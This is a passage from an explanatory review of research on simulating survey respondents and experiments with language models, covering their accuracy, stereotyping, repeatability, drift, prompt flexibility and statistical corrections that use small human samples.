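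One possible reason is that people write much more about how groups disagree in politics than about how long members of each group wait for a service. The models' answers also differed from one another, and sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. This alone doesn't prove that the models get the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 46% of men and 54% of women agree with something. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 50%, which is 4 points off for each. A model that gives 52% and 60% is 6 points off for each, but gets the gap between them exactly right. The finding that models rarely identify the groups that differ most is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare groups.

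Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pew and Verasight both found large errors for Black Americans, and *Synthetic respondents*, by Sleegers, lists a 2024 study of climate opinion with a similar result. These groups are often hard to reach with ordinary surveys, so pollsters would be most tempted to use a model for them.

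Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared language models with stronger baselines than the average answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The simplest baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same combination of traits, such as age, sex and education. They also trained standard statistical models, such as logistic regression, on the same traits. They built all the baselines from one part of the survey data and used them to predict the rest.

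On the American questions, the best language models only matched the lookup table, and all of them did worse than the statistical models. On the international questions, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap. The language models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the problem.

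Like the average of everyone's answers, the lookup table requires people's answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question doesn't have. Even so, the models added nothing to what the demographic facts already implied about individuals. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to prompts that contain only demographic facts, so it doesn't cover fine-tuned models or twins built from long interviews.

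They also measured stereotyping as the share of the variation in answers that a person's group explains. For political views and confidence in banks, this share was about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

This share can rise even if the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation within each is 1. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation. If a model keeps both averages but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.1, group membership explains 50%. A high share may therefore mean that the model exaggerates the gap between groups, or that it makes the members of each group too alike.

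The number of simulated respondents matters too. Chen and colleagues used about 100 per question, while the human shares came from the full surveys. With 100 people and seven political positions, politics would appear to explain about 6% of the variation by chance, even if it explained none. Chance can't account for the 67% figure, but it may account for some of the milder exaggerations unless the calculation corrects for it.

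Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at the gaps between segments of the population, in a task where a team has to choose which segment to target. The models made these gaps two to four times too large. A team relying on the models would have chosen the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of the international cases, the models showed a division between segments that did not exist among real people.

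Even the amount of detail in the description of a group can change the result. If 80% of younger men and 70% of older men support a policy, support among all men must be between 70% and 80%. Li and colleagues call this requirement structural consistency, and the models they tested often violated it. A model might give 55% when the prompt mentions only "a man", but 80% when it says he is younger and 70% when it says he is older. Two researchers using the same model would then publish different totals if one simulated men in general and the other simulated younger and older men separately. Surveys of people don't have this problem, because grouping the same answers by age doesn't change the total.

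### Repeatability and accuracy

Companies can easily show that their simulated samples give the same result twice. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether this consistency is a sign of accuracy, using a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. They ran the survey in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each time, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a study with 11,648 observations and 123 variables. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on the blog of the research centre that published the paper, summarizes the results.

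The researchers created simulated respondents in three ways. They asked the model for a whole batch in a single prompt, generated them one after another, or had the model write a varied set of personas and then expand it into a larger sample.

| Source of the answers | Average rate of passing consistency checks |
|---|---|
| Single batch | 0.59 |
| One respondent after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas, then expansion | 0.86 |
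| People | 0.87 |

The most elaborate method was therefore almost as repeatable as surveys of new people. But agreement with people's answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability.

Repeating a survey only reveals errors that differ from one run to the next. If b is the error that every run shares and s is the typical random error of one run, the typical error of the average of n runs is

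√(b² + s²/n)

If all runs share an error of 8 points and each adds a random error of 4, a single run is typically off by 8.9 points and the average of 16 runs by 8.1. More runs cannot bring the typical error below 8. A model at temperature zero could even give the same wrong answer every week. A low consistency score is still a useful warning, because a sample whose results change from run to run is unlikely to match anyone else's results.

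Repeatability also varied with what the survey measured. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while opinions of products, scales made of several questions and relationships between variables were much less stable. Many researchers want to study such relationships, for example whether people who care about animals buy more meat substitutes. Bisbee had earlier found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* that simulated answers can match people's averages and still get these relationships wrong.

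### The direction and size of experimental effects

Experimental results seem easier for models to reproduce than poll results, because an error that affects both groups in an experiment equally cancels out when the groups are compared. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, earlier research found that models could reproduce the direction of experimental effects but tended to overestimate their size.

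Researchers often summarize such comparisons with the correlation between predicted and real effects across many experiments. As with Maier and colleagues' product ratings, a correlation ignores how large the differences are. It also ignores any constant error. In this invented example, four messages change people's support for a policy by 1 to 4 percentage points:

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with people | Average miss |
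|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Model that exaggerates fivefold | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Model that is always 2.5 too low | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Prediction of no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2.5 |

Both models' predictions correlate perfectly with the measured effects and correctly rank D as the best message. But the first model's average error is four times as large as the error from predicting that no message works, and the second model gets the direction of the effect wrong for half of the messages.

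The correlation also depends on the order in which researchers subtract one condition's result from the other's. If one message raises support by 3 points compared with another, the effect can be recorded as 3 or −3. Suppose the real effects in four experiments are 2, 3, −2 and −3, and a model predicts 10, 10, −10 and −10. The correlation is 0.98, although the model gets only the directions right. If the researchers instead subtract so that every real effect is positive, every prediction becomes 10, and the correlation is undefined because the predictions don't vary. A study of simulated experiments should therefore also report how often the predicted direction is right and how large the predicted effects are compared with the real ones.

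Errors in effect size matter most to someone planning an experiment. If answers vary equally, the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the median simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one, even with the fullest information about each person. A planner who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed, such as 50 instead of 1,200. The real experiment would then probably fail to detect the effect, and the planner might wrongly conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

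Models may match published experiments only because they memorized the results. Wang, Hunt and colleagues used an unpublished experiment, and even the fine-tuned models failed to reproduce its effects reliably. But we can't tell from one experiment with an unusual task how often models get the direction of a new effect right.

Researchers at Prolific recommend using simulations for exploration and a sense of direction, not for measurement. Prolific supplies human participants for studies, so it has a stake in the answer. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer matters and tried to reproduce their answers with increasingly detailed personas, up to full interview transcripts.

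The advice fits the errors above, but relying on a model for "direction" is safer in some comparisons than in others. A company that uses a model to cut forty slogans to ten and then tests those ten on people needs only a roughly correct ranking, and it can discover mistakes cheaply. Estimating national support for a politician who is polled often is also fairly safe if an error of several points would not change the decision. The company takes a much bigger risk if it asks the model which group of customers to target, because the answer depends on small differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models chose the wrong group at least half the time.

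## How researchers' choices change the results, and how human data can correct them

Anyone who simulates people with a language model has to choose a model, prompt, settings and scoring method. Often several options are equally defensible, which researchers call analytic flexibility. If those options lead to different results, a published simulation partly reflects which ones its author happened to pick.

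### 252 simulations of the same people

*The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Data* (Cummins, 2025) simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. These people had filled in two questionnaires for a large psychology study. One measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

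Cummins used nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. Five ran at four temperatures and the other four at high and low reasoning effort, which makes 28 model settings. Cummins combined each setting with three amounts of demographic information (none, age and gender, or a longer list) and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time). That gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

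| Measure of quality | Among people | Across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people's scores and their simulated scores, "deserve" questionnaire | – | −0.27 to 0.36 |
| The same, gut feelings | – | −0.25 to 0.32 |
| Wasserstein distance, "deserve" questionnaire | 0.03 between two resamples | 0.19 on average |
| The same, gut feelings | 0.02 between two resamples | 0.07 on average |
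| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.26 to 0.71 |

Configurations that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on others. Those that ranked people well on one questionnaire did tend to rank them well on the other (a correlation of 0.40 across configurations). But how well a configuration matched the distribution of answers on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it did so on the other (0.12, not statistically significant). Ranking people well was also only weakly associated with the error in the last row of the table. If that score is the absolute error that Cummins describes, configurations that ranked people better tended to have slightly larger errors.

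The closest estimate of the correlation between the questionnaires, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with the longer list of demographics and one question per prompt. With everything else unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00 and a temperature of 1.5 gave −0.18. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Cummins ran each configuration only once and a correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1. But the full range, from −0.26 to 0.71, is too wide for chance alone. A researcher who had run just one configuration could not have known where in that range the result lay.

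In a larger study, *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the best choice of model depends on what is being measured. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions on Chinese social media to the collapse of a company's shares. They compared each model's answers with a group's using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Without any personal information in the prompt, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B was the best of the eleven on religion (0.17) and the worst on the share collapse (0.83).

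They then gradually gave three of the models more facts about each person. In 26% of the steps, accuracy for individuals and the match with the whole group moved in opposite directions. For example, when Qwen3-235B received 25% of the available facts instead of 12.5%, it predicted more people's views on immigration correctly, but it gave the answer "quite good" 44% of the time, up from 35%, although only 31% of people had chosen it. Many steps changed a score by only a percent or two, so part of the 26% may be noise. The match with the whole group stopped improving at around 50 to 100 simulated people.

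### The same prompt three months later

Keeping every choice fixed doesn't guarantee the same result later, because companies update their models. This is called model drift. Bisbee and colleagues ran into it in 2023, when they had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 real respondents to the American election surveys of 2016 and 2020. The simulated respondents rated political, racial and religious groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers ran one version of the prompt in April, June and July, and OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs. The line that best predicted July's ratings from April's was

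July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

so a rating of 10 in April became 26.5 on average, and a rating of 90 became 86.5. Random draws flatten such a line a little even when the model stays the same, because an extreme rating is usually less extreme the second time. But the line for June had a slope of 0.93, no flatter than chance would make it, so the update probably caused most of the change in July. OpenAI withdrew the older version that September, and nobody can now repeat the April run.

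Leaving political views out of the respondent's description greatly increased the error for political parties, gay people and Muslims, while leaving out demographics made almost no difference. Writing the persona as "I am" instead of "You are" made the simulated public less polarised, which was more realistic, but increased the average error.

Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how ratings depended on traits such as age, race and party. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those for real people, and 32% of these (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may do better, but any model's answers could still drift if a company updates it without changing its name.

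### Choosing a prompt after seeing the result

P-hacking means analysing data in several ways and reporting the analysis that gives a statistically significant result, usually a p-value below 0.05. Suppose a new slogan has no effect, but each analysis has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. With ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Trying ten prompts and reporting the one that shows an effect creates the same problem, although the figure would differ because prompts for the same model are rarely independent.

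Researchers can do this without being dishonest. A researcher who gets a strange result will look for a fault in the prompt, and one who gets the expected result usually won't. Simulation also strengthens the temptation, because another run costs very little, while another survey of people costs thousands of dollars. Researchers can also choose any number of simulated respondents. With enough of them, a tiny difference between the model's answers to two slogans becomes statistically significant, whether or not people would react to the slogans differently.

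The best measurements of this danger come from using models to label texts for researchers rather than to answer as people. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

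For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. The share was still 70% with only the seven best models. Where human labels did show an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68% of cases. Baumann and colleagues point out that p-hacking changes the analysis, while a new prompt changes the data, so both can affect the same study.

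Researchers who use only one reasonable combination can also reach wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues averaged two error rates, one for false positives and one for effects that were missed or reversed. This average was 31% for the best models, about 50% for the smallest and 53% for random labels. Errors were especially common for p-values near the 0.05 threshold, where changing a few labels can change whether a result is statistically significant.

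Whether a prompt contained examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the study's statistical model could explain. But two prompts that are equally reliable on average can go wrong on different hypotheses, so it is still easy to find a prompt that gives a false result. Careful prompt writing therefore does little to protect against researchers choosing a prompt by its result.

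### Correcting the average with a small human sample

A researcher who can afford to survey some people can use their answers to estimate the model's error and subtract it. The method needs a large group of people whose traits are known, a simulated answer for each of them, and real answers from a random sample of the group:

corrected mean = simulated mean − (simulated mean in the sample − human mean in the sample)

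In a hypothetical example, a model simulates the answers of 10,000 real people, and 62% of the simulated answers support a policy. The researcher then surveys 200 of those people and finds that 50% support it, compared with 60% of their simulated answers. The model overestimated support by 10 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.52.

The result is two points higher than the 50% in the human sample because the model predicted 60% support among these 200 people and 62% in the whole group, which suggests that the sample has slightly too few supporters. But if the people who agree to answer aren't a random sample, the model's error among them may differ from its error in the rest of the group, which would make the correction wrong.

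Whether this improves on the human sample depends on how well the model tells people apart. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimator with a weight λ on the simulated answers:

estimate = λ × simulated mean + (human mean in the sample − λ × simulated mean in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If N people have only a simulated answer and n people have both, the variance of the estimate is

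λ² Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

With very many simulated answers, the first term is close to zero. Suppose human and simulated answers have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across people. At a weight of 1, the second term is then

(σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) / n = 2(1 − ρ)σ² / n

The human sample alone has a variance of σ²/n. The unweighted correction is more precise only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so ρ must be above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the simulated answers adds more noise than it removes. If the simulated answers vary less than people's, ρ only has to exceed half the spread ratio. A model with a spread ratio of 0.6 would need a correlation above 0.3.

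Tuning the weight avoids the loss. With equal variances, the best weight is ρ, and the variance falls to (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, which is never higher than the variance from the human sample alone. The table shows how many people a human-only sample would need to match the precision of each method with 100 people.

| Correlation | Human sample alone | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 63 | 104 |
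| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 250 | 278 |

Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with their humans, and Kinzinger and Hartmann's best ones reached 0.59. With a tuned weight, the first kind of twin would be worth about four extra people per hundred surveyed, and the second kind more than fifty. In the invented case, a weight of 0.2 would move the estimate only from 50% to 50.4%. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, so it's still possible for the twins to make the result slightly less precise.

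### Spending a limited number of human answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on Americans' daily calorie intake and two Pew questions, with 100 human answers for each. They simulated everyone else's answers with four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, using personas or fine-tuning.

| | Average error of the estimate | Change in what the human sample is worth |
|---|---|---|
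| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Correction with a weight of 1 | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The ranges cover the four ways of simulating people. The weight of 1 reduced the value of the human sample by about a third or more, as expected when simulated answers correlate weakly with real ones. The tuned weight gave small gains, the largest being 14% for calorie intake with personas.

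Most of the fall in error, from 35% or more to about 5%, came from the 100 people's data rather than the simulation. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates were close to what the human samples alone would have given. The last column shows the small gain from adding the model.

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune a model, but they can't use the same answers to correct its estimates. A fine-tuned model fits the people it was trained on unusually well, so comparing it with them would make its error look too small. Krsteski and colleagues therefore divided 1,000 answers about calorie intake between the two uses. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but also more biased, and the gain was very uncertain. They recommend using most of the answers for correction,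 unless the aim is a better model for follow-up questions.

A single correction for everyone can also make a subgroup's estimate worse. In the calorie data, it lowered the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. It also doesn't correct individual answers, so it doesn't make a digital twin more like the person it represents.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes a related approach. As Krsteski and colleagues describe it, researchers use the model's predictions as extra observations alongside the human ones. The paper's subtitle fairly calls the models "potentially informative observations", since the gain depends on how informative the predictions are about people.

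Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they applied two corrections to text labels. Both reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%, but the corrected analyses missed many more real effects than the uncorrected ones. This comparison makes the uncorrected analyses look better than they are, because they found many real effects partly by reporting effects too readily. A more serious problem is that using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall error on average, about 20%. One of the two corrections uses a weight of 1, which may explain some of its poor performance.

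### Experiments with no human answers yet

These corrections require human answers to the question being studied, but companies would often prefer to test a new product feature without showing it to anyone. Many online companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), works out when language models could validly replace the users in these tests.

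They borrow an idea from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take years. Blood pressure is then a surrogate for the outcome that matters. In their framework, the model's answer is the surrogate. The researcher uses past experiments to learn what people with given traits did, on average, when the model gave a particular answer:

μ(traits, model's answer) = average human outcome for those traits and that answer

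In the new experiment, the researcher uses μ to convert each simulated answer, then compares the averages for the two versions. The conversion corrects for answers that are on the wrong scale or consistently too high, but the method depends on two assumptions.

Surrogacy means that once we know a person's traits and the model's answer, knowing which version the person saw doesn't help us predict what they did. This assumption fails if a new page loads slowly and annoys users, but the model only reads a description of it. Comparability means that the relationship between the model's answers and people's behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones, and that the old data include people and answers similar to those in the new one.

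Randomness in the model's answers also shrinks the estimated effect. Under a simple linear model, the share of the effect that remains is

R = V / (V + s² / K)

V is the variance of the model's average answers among people with the same traits, s² is the variance of repeated answers to the same prompt, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V equals s², using one answer per person recovers half of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 91%.

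Persson and colleagues tried the framework on old headline tests from the website Upworthy. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't, and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on each. In the real tests, the question headlines had lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated effect, percentage points | Share of the human effect |
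|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's average prediction | −0.045 | 39% |
| Straight-line calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Two flexible calibrations | −0.079 and −0.072 | 68% and 62% |

After flexible calibration, a third of the gap remains, although according to the paper's summary the gap is closed. The remainder is small enough to be sampling error, but the test can't rule out a real gap. This was also a fairly easy case, because the calibration used data from other headline tests on the same website.

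Researchers can use past experiments to detect a bad surrogate. If the converted answers differ from the human average in either version, surrogacy has failed or the calibration is wrong. The straight-line calibration failed such a check on the Upworthy data, while the flexible ones passed. Passing doesn't prove that the next experiment will work, since a new feature may affect people in a way that no earlier one did. The researchers also derived a limit on the error that results when old and new data overlap too little, but for Upworthy the limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because a click rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hardest to justify for truly new treatments, where companies would gain most from skipping the human test.

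They therefore recommend a human pilot whose size depends on the stakes. A small change to a familiar page may not need a pilot if the model has done well on similar changes. The pilot should be larger when a wrong decision would be expensive or the treatment is unlike anything in the past data, and a large enough pilot is an ordinary A/B test.

### Reporting and robustness checks

Readers therefore need to know what a researcher tried before publishing. Bisbee and colleagues raise the possibility of preregistering prompts (recording them publicly before the study) and archiving old models. Researchers can still run an archived open model after a company has withdrawn its own, though a large one requires expensive hardware and some programming skill.

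Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers preregister the model, its settings, the hypotheses and the rule for choosing between prompts. Researchers should then report the results of every combination they tested, and publish their code with both the human and the model-generated data. This lets readers check whether the published result is typical of those combinations or the most favorable one.

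Simulations usually need some trial and error, so researchers may have to change a plan written before the first run. Cummins suggests that they preregister once they have settled on a configuration, and list the ones they tried and rejected. Cummins also recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the result under every plausible configuration and marks the choices behind each one. If the result barely changes with temperature but reverses between models, the researcher knows that the choice of model needs a better justification.

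Agreement between configurations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share an error. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option in a list, so testing them with the options always in the same order would have given a consistent but wrong result. Researchers could have detected the error only by changing the order or comparing the models' answers with people's.

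Human data can also mislead if a researcher uses the same answers to choose a configuration and to judge it. If none of Cummins's 252 configurations had any ability to rank the 85 people, and their errors were independent, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. The best correlations actually observed were 0.36 and 0.32. A researcher who chooses the best configuration this way should test it on new people before relying on it.
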